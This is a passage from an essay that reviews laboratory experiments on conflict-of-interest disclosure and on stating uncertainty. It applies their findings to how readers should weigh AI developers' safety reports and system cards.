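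The prospect of punishment can change behaviour too. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) gave students acting as investors 100 points, worth $10, and asked them to predict a hidden number. The points an investor staked doubled if the prediction was within 10 of the true number and halved otherwise. An adviser knew that the number was between 26 and 50, while the investor knew only that it was between 1 and 100. The adviser's pay rose with the investor's prediction, but only if the investor staked something. The honest suggestion was 38, the middle of the adviser's range, and the true number was 32.

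In half the sessions, investors could also choose, before seeing the result, to have a misleading adviser fined 25 points. An investor who chose this and then lost money paid 10 points and got nothing back.

| | Distance of advice from 38 | Investor's error | Investor's earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden conflict, no fines | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| Hidden conflict, fines possible | 20 | 23 | 102 |
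| Disclosed conflict, no fines | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosed conflict, fines possible | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Disclosure without fines improved advice slightly, though the improvement could be chance. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure had made advice worse. Church and Kuang suggest that advisers held back from biasing their advice more because a suspicious investor could refuse to invest. With no fines available, 22% of investors refused after a disclosure, compared with none when the conflict was hidden. Advice became clearly better only when disclosure and fines were combined. Fines had no effect on their own, presumably because investors who didn't know of the conflict had no reason to use them. With both in place, only 15% of investors chose to fine, so the threat of a fine seems to explain most of the improvement.

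### How realistic are the favourable results?

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically clear when an adviser is lying. In Church and Kuang's experiment, for example, a suggestion of 70 had to be false, and the fine was automatic if the investor had asked for it and lost money. An adviser who valued a coin jar at $24, by contrast, might have believed that estimate.

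They make the same objection to an experiment by Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt (2009), who found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could form reputations and their audience received feedback. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value to within a very narrow range, and many gave advice outside it. Feedback then exposed the lie before the next round. A disclosed conflict of interest is damning when the audience has just caught the adviser lying, but patients rarely get such proof about a doctor. Loewenstein and colleagues had already doubted that fines or long feedback would be practical where bias is hard to identify.

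Cain and Banker see a related weakness in Sah's experiments. In some of them, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, so recommending the other was a plain lie, while the financial advisers could claim to have acted in good faith. The difference between medicine and finance might therefore have come from deniability. Cain and Banker accept that other versions corrected this, but say those versions show only that medical norms reduce deliberate lying after a disclosure. Most doctors with a conflict of interest sincerely prefer the treatment that also pays them, so reminding them to be honest may not help.

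Cain is defending his own results here, but his objection is a good one, although clear-cut lying is not enough to make disclosure work. In the first dots experiment, advisers knew the exact total, so those who inflated it were lying, and disclosure still made their advice worse. Those advisers faced no fine and had no further rounds in which to lose business, whereas lying could hurt the advisers in Church and Kuang's and Koch and Schmidt's experiments. The chance that liars will be caught and penalized seems to be what makes disclosure useful.

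Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested a case in between, where advisers had a reputation to protect but a little bias was hard to detect. In each round an investor picked one of two advisers, read the values that adviser reported for two coin jars, and chose a jar. The adviser earned 75 cents for each investor who picked them, and another 50 cents if that investor chose jar A. Afterwards the investor learned the value of the chosen jar and got a rough indication of the other jar's value, then rated the adviser from one to five stars. Later investors saw the average rating, and an extra star made an adviser about 32 percentage points more likely to be picked.

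Most jars appeared twice, once as jar A and once as jar B, so Deck and Tracy could compare how advisers valued the same coins with and without a bonus attached. Advisers valued a jar 52 cents higher when it carried the bonus, but only if the conflict was disclosed. When it was hidden, reputation was enough to keep their advice unbiased.

The experiment had only 36 advisers, and the result is borderline once the analysis accounts for each adviser making many estimates. The bias was also small, about 3% of what the jars held. Coin-jar advisers with no reputation to protect had given estimates $7.10 above their private guesses. Deck and Tracy warn that their advisers earned most of their money from being chosen, and that a larger bonus for steering the choice might produce a different result. Their investors did not give biased advisers lower ratings, probably because they couldn't see the bias.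 This fits Cain and Banker's argument, since reputation can restrain only exaggeration that an audience can notice.

### What carries over to AI developers

In the experiments, the audience learned from the disclosure about a motive they could not otherwise have discovered, and advisers could adjust to the audience's increased suspicion. Readers of a safety report already know that the developer wants to sell its model, so few learn of a new motive when Anthropic says that it ran most of its tests in-house. Strategic exaggeration should therefore be about as strong with that statement as without it. The feeling of having warned people could still make a difference, because it comes from writing the disclosure, even if readers learn nothing from it.

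The room for exaggeration also varies within a report. A benchmark score is a definite figure that the author knows, like the total number of dots. A judgment that the model falls below a danger threshold is more like a coin-jar valuation, because a range of answers is defensible and an author could lean towards the convenient one without noticing. If the experimental results apply to safety reports, disclosure is more likely to worsen a report's conclusions than its figures.

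Legal penalties probably have the same uneven effect. Church and Kuang cite an experiment in which a rule against fraud led to more precise and informative disclosures, and developers face legal duties that the coin-jar advisers did not. But Church and Kuang could fine advisers only because they had defined bad advice as anything more than 10 away from the true number. A court could similarly penalize a developer for reporting a false figure, but it would find it harder to decide whether the developer was wrong to judge a score of 0.40 low enough to be safe.

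Developers have reputations to protect, because they publish a report with nearly every major model and their customers can go elsewhere. Deck and Tracy's results suggest that this would keep exaggeration fairly small. However, the investors in their experiment learned at the end of every round what their chosen jar was worth. Someone who relies on a test that found no ability to help with biological weapons may never learn whether the result was right, because a model could have a dangerous ability for years without anyone using it to do harm.

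Two other differences suggest that developers might behave worse than the volunteers. Developers write for a large public they will never meet, and Sah and Loewenstein note that psychological distance from the people receiving advice is likely to increase bias. Developers also write in teams. Cain reviews experiments in which groups cooperated less with other groups than individuals did with each other, and he argues that groups of advisers may bend disclosure rules more readily than a single adviser would. He calls this evidence plausible but not indisputable. But a large company, unlike a small group of students in a laboratory, has staff whose job is to object to misleading sentences.

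In most of these experiments, volunteers could distort only a number, but people writing a report can also choose how hard it is to understand. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested people who had to report private information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, which usually benefited them because readers made systematic mistakes. A developer legally required to publish a caveat may still be able to choose between a plain sentence at the front and a technical passage 140 pages later.

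Advisers in these experiments disclosed only their interests, and none could admit that the evidence itself was weak. An evaluator who thinks three days of testing is too short can write a caveat or press for more time, and the caveat is easier. The coin-jar advisers had no equivalent choice. Cain and Banker suggest that the simplest danger of disclosure, that it replaces efforts to reduce conflicts of interest, may be the most consequential. A paragraph about limited elicitation could similarly replace better elicitation.

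Many of the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments gave up a conflict of interest rather than disclose it, which gives some reason to hope that developers would fix a weak test rather than disclose it. But the advisers could avoid the conflict by choosing a different pay scheme, which cost them a dollar or two, while a developer may have to delay a release to fix a test.

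## Laboratory experiments on people who receive a disclosure

When advisers slant their advice more after disclosing a conflict of interest, the people they advise have to discount it more to avoid being worse off than they would have been without the disclosure. In the coin-jar study, they discounted it too little. Other experiments suggest two reasons: a suggested number still influences people who know it is biased, and people who face an adviser in person sometimes follow advice they don't believe.

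### Warnings about a suggested number

Daylian Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million. Before giving each estimate, students had to say whether the true figure was above or below a suggested one, which was either 50% too high (422 million for the population) or 50% too low (141 million). Accurate estimates improved a student's chance of winning one of three $100 prizes, so they had good reason to ignore a misleading suggestion.

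Each student also read one of four warnings. One said that the suggestions came from someone who wanted answers that were "artificially high", and another that they came from someone who wanted low answers. A third said that a random process had generated the suggestions. The fourth imitated the small print of financial firms and said only that the source "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another."

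Answers that followed a high suggestion were about 0.7 standard deviations above those that followed a low one. The choice of warning made no significant difference to the answers, even though students who knew that someone was pushing them upwards should have corrected downwards, while students with the vague warning had no reason to prefer either direction.

Cain and Moore's experiment is thin evidence. Cain calls it an "unwritten experiment" and describes it only in a paragraph of his dissertation. If they divided the students evenly, each combination of suggestion and warning had about 14 people, too few to detect a moderate effect. Cain also mentions no group that received a suggestion without a warning. So although specific warnings did no better than vague ones, the experiment can't show that warnings are useless.

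Other research on anchoring supports the same conclusion. Cain cites a mock trial in which the plaintiff asked for damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million respectively, although the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. Jurors would also have known, without a disclosure, that the plaintiff's request was self-interested.

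Cain and Moore never told students how far off the suggestion was, and even their specific warnings gave only the direction of the error. Some caveats in AI safety reports do indicate how large the error could be. OpenAI, for example, reported a second biology score for GPT-6 Astra that counted every refusal as a success, so readers could adjust their estimates towards a specific number. A sentence saying that refusals "may have affected the results" would not have given them that number. The second score seems likely to help, but Cain and Moore didn't test a warning of that kind.

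Another possible remedy is to give the warning before the number. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) tested this in an online version of the coin-jar task, where people valued jars from small photographs with the help of a suggested value. Putting the disclosure before the suggestion reduced the average error by about 24 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. But the disclosure and the suggestion came close together in either order. In a long report, readers may have much more time to get used to a conclusion before they reach the caveat, or they may never reach it.

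### Trusting advice less and following it more

Anchoring affects what people believe, but in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain studied how disclosure can change what people do without persuading them of anything.

The researchers recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, the chooser, who had to pick one of two dice to roll for a prize. Die A's prizes included a $20 Amazon voucher, while die B's best prize was a $5 voucher. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred A. Most advisers had a conflict of interest because they got their own roll only if the chooser picked B. Each adviser wrote a recommendation on a form that also listed all the prizes, handed it to the chooser, and watched them decide. Some advisers with a conflict also had to copy out a statement explaining that it was in their interest for the chooser to pick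 B.

When advisers recommended B, 81% of choosers took it if the adviser had disclosed the conflict of interest, compared with 53% if the adviser had not. Yet choosers who read the disclosure were less inclined to think the adviser had put the choosers' interests first, and they were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

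The choosers could see every prize, so they didn't need the adviser to tell them which die was better. Many picked die B even though they rated die A as more attractive. A researcher who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the disclosure worked as a warning, and one who measured only choices would have wrongly concluded that it made the advice more convincing. Sah and colleagues attributed the result to the panhandler effect, in which choosers take the disclosure as a request for a favour.

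They repeated the comparison with larger prizes, with one prize that only the adviser knew about, and with different degrees of privacy. The table covers choosers whose adviser recommended the worse die.

| Situation | Took the worse die, no disclosure | Took the worse die, adviser disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prizes | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| One prize known only to the adviser | 64% | 87% |
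| Deciding in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
| The same people, free to change their minds after the adviser left | 28% | 50% |
| Deciding only after the adviser had left | 15% | 59% |

Time to reconsider helped people who received a disclosure. Of those who had chosen the worse die in front of their adviser, 43% switched once the adviser was gone, while nobody in the group without disclosure did. Deciding alone also helped, but disclosure still roughly quadrupled the share in that group who followed bad advice. These people had met the adviser, who would learn their choice days later by receiving a voucher or not.

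The pressure also fell when someone else revealed the conflict. In one experiment, 84% of choosers took the worse die when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when the experimenters disclosed it in a note. A further experiment varied whether the adviser knew about the note. Compliance was 92% when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, 72% when the chooser got a note and the adviser knew about it, and 47% when the chooser got a note and the adviser didn't know. Trust was about equally low in all three groups, but they differed in whether refusing would send the adviser a message.

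After reading the note, 52% of people took the worse die, almost the same as the 53% who did so without any disclosure in the first experiment. The prizes differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a third party's disclosure avoided the harm of a personal one but didn't protect people any better than no disclosure.

### Pressure on people who read a document

Most readers of an AI safety report decide what to think in private, so much of what produced the results in the table does not apply to them. Experiments in which people only imagine an adviser better indicate how these readers might react.

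Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants played patients and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. Participants trusted the doctor less when he disclosed that he would gain financially, although the advice was otherwise identical. They also reported more insinuation anxiety about turning down the recommendation. Insinuation anxiety differs from the panhandler effect in that the patient is protecting the doctor's feelings rather than his income.

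Loewenstein, Sah and Cain later tested whether this anxiety was strong enough to change decisions. In an online version with 785 participants, it wasn't. When the doctor disclosed the conflict, people's average willingness to follow the doctor's advice fell from 3.7 to 3.1 on a five-point scale. It fell further, to 2.9, when the clinic's director disclosed the conflict instead.

The result reversed when the same researchers sent a real adviser onto a ferry. He offered passengers either $5 in cash or a lottery ticket worth slightly less on average, and earned 50 cents for each person who took the ticket. Without advice, 8% chose the ticket. That rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he also disclosed his bonus. The increase came almost entirely from women, and the researchers could only guess why. People who only imagine such a conversation may underestimate how awkward it would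 be to refuse.

A system card reader who is a stranger to the developer resembles the online participants more than the ferry passengers. Disclosing that the developer ran its own tests should therefore lower that reader's trust without adding much pressure to agree.

The pressure could return for people who have to deal with the developer afterwards, such as an outside evaluator who depends on it for access. An official whose agency relies on voluntary cooperation may also feel it in a meeting where the company has just disclosed its conflicts of interest. The die experiments suggest precautions, such as reaching a conclusion before the meeting, or at least not agreeing to anything during it. These people could also learn about the company's interests from someone else, preferably without the company knowing. Sah and colleagues recommend giving people an impersonal way to reject advice.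 For an evaluator, this could be a standard form with a box for "evidence insufficient".

### A second opinion

A reader who can't tell how far to discount a biased source could compare it with an unbiased one. In the last study of Cain and colleagues' 2011 paper, people who had only one adviser took biased advice more or less at face value, whether or not they knew of the adviser's conflict of interest. Those who also heard from an adviser without a conflict gave the biased advice less weight.

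On closer analysis, the remedy turned out to be fragile. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, people weighed the advice properly only when four conditions held together:

- they knew that the unbiased adviser was unbiased;
- they knew that the other adviser had a conflict of interest;
- the conflicted advice was clearly biased;
- both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

System cards meet some of these conditions. A card that prints outside groups' findings next to the developer's own delivers both together, and everyone knows that the developer wants to sell its model. But the outside groups may not count as unbiased if they depend on the developer for access, and a developer's slant is seldom obvious. A reader can't easily see that a threshold of 0.60 is too generous, whereas a suggestion that a modest jar of coins holds $90 immediately looks suspicious. The second opinion must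 also address the same question as the first. Apollo Research's three days of testing Astra for deception can't show whether OpenAI set its biology thresholds correctly.

A second opinion may also affect the first adviser. Sah and Loewenstein, in *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, ran four experiments in which advisers gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was of low quality and shrank when they knew it was of high quality. If developers behave the same way, a brief outside test with poor access could do harm by reassuring readers and by making the developer less careful. The prospect of a thorough test could lead the developer to improve its own section.

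Robertson also found that disclosure improved people's estimates when an unbiased adviser was available, but that people were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice. So if readers have to seek out an independent evaluation published elsewhere, probably too few of them will.

### When the reader has little to fall back on

People who reject biased advice must replace it with something, usually their own judgment. Robertson's experiment shows how large the resulting errors can be. His participants saw only small, low-resolution photographs of the jars, and the suggested values came from the averages in the original coin-jar study. He measured participants' errors against the private estimates of well-informed advisers who had no conflict of interest.

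| Advice received | Average error |
|---|---|
| From an unbiased adviser | $3.56 |
| From a biased adviser, conflict hidden | $4.85 |
| From a biased adviser, conflict disclosed | $6.49 |
| None | $9.76 |

Biased advice was much better than none, even with the conflict disclosed. Robertson copied the original advisers' behaviour, so the suggestions that came with a disclosure were about $4 higher on average than those that came without one. The rise from $4.85 to $6.49 therefore shows that readers failed to make up for worse advice. It doesn't show that disclosure itself confuses people, or what readers would have done if the advice had stayed the same, which is closer to the situation of someone reading a finished report.

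Robertson argues that the value of disclosure depends on how much more the adviser knows than the person being advised. He thinks stockbrokers know little more than their clients about which shares to pick, so a warning that makes clients rely on their own judgment removes the bias and does little harm. When the adviser knows much more, the same warning can lead people to replace a biased expert's advice with their own unbiased but less accurate guess.

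He estimates that the laypeople's errors in his experiment were more than four times as large as the experts', but this exaggerates the gap because he measured the two groups' errors differently. For the laypeople, he averaged the sizes of the individual errors. For the experts, he took the difference between their average guess and the average true value, so guesses that were too high cancelled out guesses that were too low. The table still supports his broader point, because people did far better with advice than without it.

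The gap in knowledge between developer and reader varies within an AI safety report. The developer knows far more than any reader about what a model did in a test, so a reader who rejects those results because the company has an interest in them has very little else to go on. The developer has no such advantage in judging whether society should accept a given risk, and an official or an ordinary citizen may be at least as well placed to decide. An admission of a conflict of interest should therefore lead a careful reader to use the test results with some caution and set aside the company's view of what risk is acceptable, instead of discounting the whole report equally.

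### The penalty for candour

The advice discussed so far has mostly been bad, so a fall in trust was at least partly deserved. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) examines advisers who disclose a conflict but give good advice, and finds that they lose trust anyway. Robertson also concludes that disclosure may hurt people when an adviser has a conflict but hasn't slanted the advice, which is the majority of cases.

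Developers have a reason to withhold a limitation if disclosing it makes readers trust them less. Two companies might test their models equally well and reach equally sound conclusions. At both, the safety team reports to the executive responsible for the launch, but only one company says so. If readers trust that company less, its honesty has put it at a disadvantage, and its readers are worse informed because they now doubt a sound conclusion. The company may leave the sentence out next time. Requiring both companies to disclose would remove the disadvantage between them, although readers might still distrust both more than the evidence warranted.

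Readers don't seem to offset the penalty by giving credit for honesty. In the die experiments, choosers rated advisers who disclosed a conflict as no more honest than those who said nothing, even though the choosers didn't know that disclosure was compulsory and could have taken it as voluntary candour.

Disclosing bad news may earn more trust than disclosing a conflict of interest. Cain cites research by Mercer (2005) in which managers who warned of poor future earnings gained credibility, at least in the short term. Such a warning goes against the company's interest, while an adviser who reveals a bonus only gives the audience a reason for suspicion. Many caveats in safety reports are more like the manager's warning. Saying "Our test may have missed a dangerous ability" weakens the developer's own case for release, so readers might respect the company more for saying it. If so, developers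 have a reason to be more open about their evidence than about their interests, and readers could understand the test accurately but trust the company too much.

### Silence and complexity

How much the penalty discourages candour depends on how readers interpret omissions. If they assumed the worst whenever a developer left something out, omitting it would hurt the developer at least as much as disclosing it.

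In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin had people play a simple game in pairs. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the second player or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for accurate guesses, while the first earned more when the guess was high.

If unravelling worked perfectly, only players with a 1 would stay silent. In the experiment, players showed their high numbers and hid their low ones. Hiding low numbers benefited the players because guessers overestimated hidden numbers until they had received repeated feedback.

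The guessers had an easier task than readers of a safety report. They knew that the other player had a number, that it lay between 1 and 5, and that only self-interest could explain a refusal to show it. Readers of a system card will also rarely learn afterwards what a missing figure would have been. If the guessers were still too trusting, readers of safety reports are probably more so.

Requiring disclosure prevents silence, but people can still make what they disclose hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure*, the same researchers made the first player reveal the number but let that player present it either plainly or as a string of up to 20 numbers that the reader had to add up within a time limit. As in the game with silence, the first player earned more when the reader guessed high. Complexity was profitable because readers made mistakes, although they could have protected themselves by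 treating a long string as a sign of a low number. Jin and her co-authors suggest that readers may have been too confident in their arithmetic, or may not have asked why anyone would make a single number so hard to read.

That suspicion is harder to apply to a real report. In the game, a plain version was always available, so complexity had no innocent explanation. Some tests in a system card are complicated enough that a simple account of them would be wrong. A reader can still ask whether a particular fact needed a complicated account. The number of experts a developer consulted, the days an outside group had for testing, and the share of known dangerous models that a test caught are each a single figure, which a developer that has it can state in a sentence.

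## Experiments on stating uncertainty and the limits of a study

When a company admits that a test was short or a result imprecise, it gives readers a reason to doubt the evidence, whatever they think of its motives. Researchers have studied such admissions mainly in health advice, climate science and official statistics. They typically show one group a claim and another group the same claim with its uncertainty stated, then ask how much each group trusts it. Stating the uncertainty usually reduces trust only slightly, but few experiments have checked whether it makes readers' beliefs more accurate.

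### How much trust an admission costs

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared messages with and without stated uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies had individually found no effect. Developers who don't disclose weak tests because they fear losing public trust are probably worrying too much.

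However, many of the supposedly certain messages in these studies also contained some uncertainty. According to KFi's summary for journalists, *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), 18 of the 28 did, with words such as "about" or "maybe" in the comparison text. If both groups read hedged messages, any real effect of hedging will look smaller than it is. Dries and colleagues still found no effect when they kept only the seven studies without major flaws of this kind, but seven studies are too few to be conclusive.

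The messages were also artificial. By KFi's count, 27 of the 28 studies used invented texts and 15 didn't identify who the message came from. Readers of a system card know which company wrote it and may have held an opinion of that company for years.

An average of zero could also hide different effects for different kinds of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles and separated three kinds:

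- Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge, such as not knowing whether evaluation awareness changed a model's results.
- Technical uncertainty is imprecision in a measurement, which researchers often express as a range or margin of error.
- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or studies. Anthropic's specialists disagreed in this way when they rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan a chemical attack.

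| Type of uncertainty | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | +0.09 | Not significant |
| Technical | Not significant | −0.15 |
| Consensus | Not significant | −0.12 |

These effects, measured in standard deviations, are all small. An effect of 0.09 would move a typical reader from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. "Attitudes" covers how favourably people viewed the thing described and what they believed about it. The figure for technical uncertainty rests on only three results, and it does not fit well with an earlier review, *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020), which found that error ranges and probabilities had only positive or neutral effects, while disagreement among experts never had a positive effect.

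Someone who learns that experts disagree about a treatment has good reason to be less keen on it, so a less favourable attitude isn't necessarily a mistake.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) draw a distinction that matters more for safety reports. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, they separate direct uncertainty about a number or claim, such as a margin of error on a benchmark score, from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the underlying evidence, such as a warning that the benchmark is a poor stand-in for building a weapon. Most caveats in system cards concern indirect uncertainty, which researchers have studied much less than direct uncertainty.

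### Ranges and vague words

The best-known experiments on direct uncertainty compare stating it in numbers with stating it in words. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave the number of people out of work as 1,484,000. One group read only that figure, a second also read a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average ratings across the three topics on seven-point scales.

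| | No uncertainty stated | Range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without a significant loss of trust. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. Both described the same uncertainty, so the two groups can't both have adjusted their trust by the right amount. The unemployment range ran only about 5% either way, which suggests that people who read the vague sentence overreacted, although nobody knows what the correct trust rating would have been.

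A second experiment varied the amount of uncertainty. Some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide. In the verbal version, people read that the figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. These differences had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people given a range couldn't tell whether it was wide or narrow without more context, but they concede that this doesn't explain the verbal result.

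That is a serious failure for calibration. A reader who takes in only that a test's catch rate is "uncertain" can't judge how far the rate falls, and so can't tell how much the caveat should worry them.

Single words had even less effect. Adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure didn't make people any more uncertain about it. Technical reports often rely on words like these, and lay readers may not recognize them as caveats.

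Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about the job market. One version reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version rated the figure slightly more uncertain than readers who saw no range, and trusted it just as much. But the range included the earlier figure of 3.8%, so the reported rise might not have been real. In the short survey, the researchers didn't ask whether readers had realised this, though that question would have been a better test of whether the range had informed them.

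Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12. These losses are small, and detecting some of them took a very large sample.

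Their second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, makes it less clear why ranges do so little damage to trust. Some participants read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day, and some of those also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range meant that deaths could be nearly double the forecast, but people who saw it rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who didn't (3.94 against 3.99). They may have ignored the range, in which case it couldn't have reduced their trust in the writer. They may also have understood it and felt better informed, but the uncertainty ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

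Developers can still infer from these results that readers learn more from an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers in a system card than from a sentence about the limits of benchmarks. Readers probably also lose less trust when given the bound. But the bound accounts only for chance, not for flaws in the test, and readers may assume that a precise figure covers all the uncertainty.

### Readers who already have a view

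In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people what they believed about COVID-19 vaccines and 1,001 what they believed about extreme weather, then showed them evidence for one side or the other. Stating the evidence's uncertainty lowered people's trust in it and its source when it agreed with what they already believed, but raised their trust in it when it contradicted their beliefs.

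Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern with migration statistics. People for and against immigration reacted to uncertainty in the same way. However, everyone in that study saw the same figure, while Dries and colleagues presented opposing evidence and could compare people who agreed with it to those who didn't.

If safety reports work the same way, someone who expects GPT-6 Astra to be dangerous would trust OpenAI more for admitting the weaknesses of its biology tests, while someone who thinks such fears are exaggerated would trust it less. A survey that included both kinds of reader might find no average change in trust, which could explain some of the null results in the 2026 meta-analysis.

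The changes in trust seemed to be independent of any change in people's later beliefs about vaccines or the weather. So a company's frankness may lead readers who doubt its conclusion to trust the company more without making them more willing to accept the conclusion. Overly doubtful readers would need to become more willing to accept it to be better calibrated.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared official messages written to persuade with versions rewritten to be balanced. The balanced versions gave risks as well as benefits, stated uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. In the first experiment, nearly 2,000 unvaccinated British adults read one of two versions of a National Health Service text about COVID-19 vaccines. Readers trusted the balanced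 version about as much as the persuasive one (5.39 against 5.28 out of seven), and the two groups were equally willing to be vaccinated. People with doubts about the vaccines found the balanced version more trustworthy. Only the people most enthusiastic about the vaccines, about 14% of the sample, slightly preferred the persuasive one.

In the second experiment, about a new nuclear power plant, people rated the persuasive text as less trustworthy, yet those who read it supported nuclear power more strongly. The people who chose the worse die after a disclosure also trusted the message less but were influenced by it more. A developer that tested two drafts of a safety summary by asking readers which they trusted would therefore learn very little about which draft had misled them about the risk. The rewritten messages differed from the originals in several ways, so the experiments can't isolate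 the effect of stating uncertainty.

### Who voices the doubt, and what happens when a finding changes

A developer can admit a weakness itself or leave an outside evaluator to point it out. The nearest evidence on how readers respond to each comes from experiments with news stories about cancer research. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment by Jakob Jensen in which students read articles that attributed caveats either to the scientist who ran the study or to an unaffiliated one. Students rated scientists and journalists as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the caveats came from the study's own scientist. When researchers repeated the experiment with people recruited in shopping malls, the scientist's caveats made journalists seem more credible, but not scientists.

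Other results point the opposite way. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a later study by Jensen and colleagues in which people trusted the medical profession more when unaffiliated researchers raised the uncertainty. It also reports that sources tend to be seen as less credible when experts contradict each other than when they all agree that the matter is uncertain. If that holds for AI, a card in which the developer and an outside group both call a test inconclusive would hurt credibility less than one in which they publicly disagree, though the disagreement might inform readers better.

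The strength of the admission may matter as well. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study in which a scientist lost some trust after describing their estimate of how common long COVID was, 13%, as "of limited significance". They suspect the scientist expressed so much doubt that people questioned the result as a whole. Ratings of the scientist's integrity and competence didn't fall, so participants may have drawn a sensible conclusion about one weak estimate.

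Admitting uncertainty can also help preserve trust if the evidence later changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024) showed 800 people an invented statement from a health authority saying that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Some versions expressed uncertainty and others did not. When the finding later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a similar result from Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022), who told people that a vaccine had turned out to be less effective than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but by less if the first message had conveyed uncertainty.

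Caveats therefore give some protection to the people who write them. A developer that declares a model safe and later finds a dangerous ability will probably keep more of the public's trust if it had warned that its tests could miss one. This gives developers a useful, if selfish, reason to be candid, but it rewards even uninformative warnings. A company could attach the same vague sentence to every negative result and might still get much of the protection. Readers could also stop noticing a caveat that appears in every report. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how repeated statements of uncertainty affect trust over time.

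### What readers assume when nobody grades the evidence

Indirect uncertainty is harder to put into numbers, so some organisations use labels. Medical researchers, for example, often grade a body of evidence from "very low" to "high" quality. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, tested such labels on 2,140 Americans, who saw a graphic about how far eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. In the first of two experiments, people who read that the evidence was high quality rated its trustworthiness at 4.74 out of seven, compared with 4.11 for those who read that it was low quality. The second group also thought eye protection was less effective and said they were less likely to wear it.

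The second experiment added a group that saw no label. Their ratings were not significantly lower than the "high" group's and were clearly higher than the "low" group's, so people who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence responded as though it was good. The graphic was based on one in the medical journal *The Lancet*, which had rated the evidence on eye protection as low in certainty. The "low" label therefore shifted ratings in the right direction, and people who saw no label overrated the evidence.

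*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) extended this to 6,489 people in Britain, who read an estimate of the share of people testing positive for COVID-19 who would die. The researchers tried evidence-quality labels with and without reasons, and an ambiguous label saying the quality "could be high or could be low". The table shows how trust differed, in the last experiment, between people who saw a label and people who saw none.

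| Label | Difference in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| High | +0.16 |
| High, because experts agree | +0.18 |
| Ambiguous | −0.22 |
| Low | −0.31 |
| Low, because experts disagree | −0.23 |
| Low, because data are lacking | −0.23 |

Only the difference for the plain "low" label was statistically significant here, although the ambiguous label and both reasons for low quality had clearly lowered trust in the earlier experiments.

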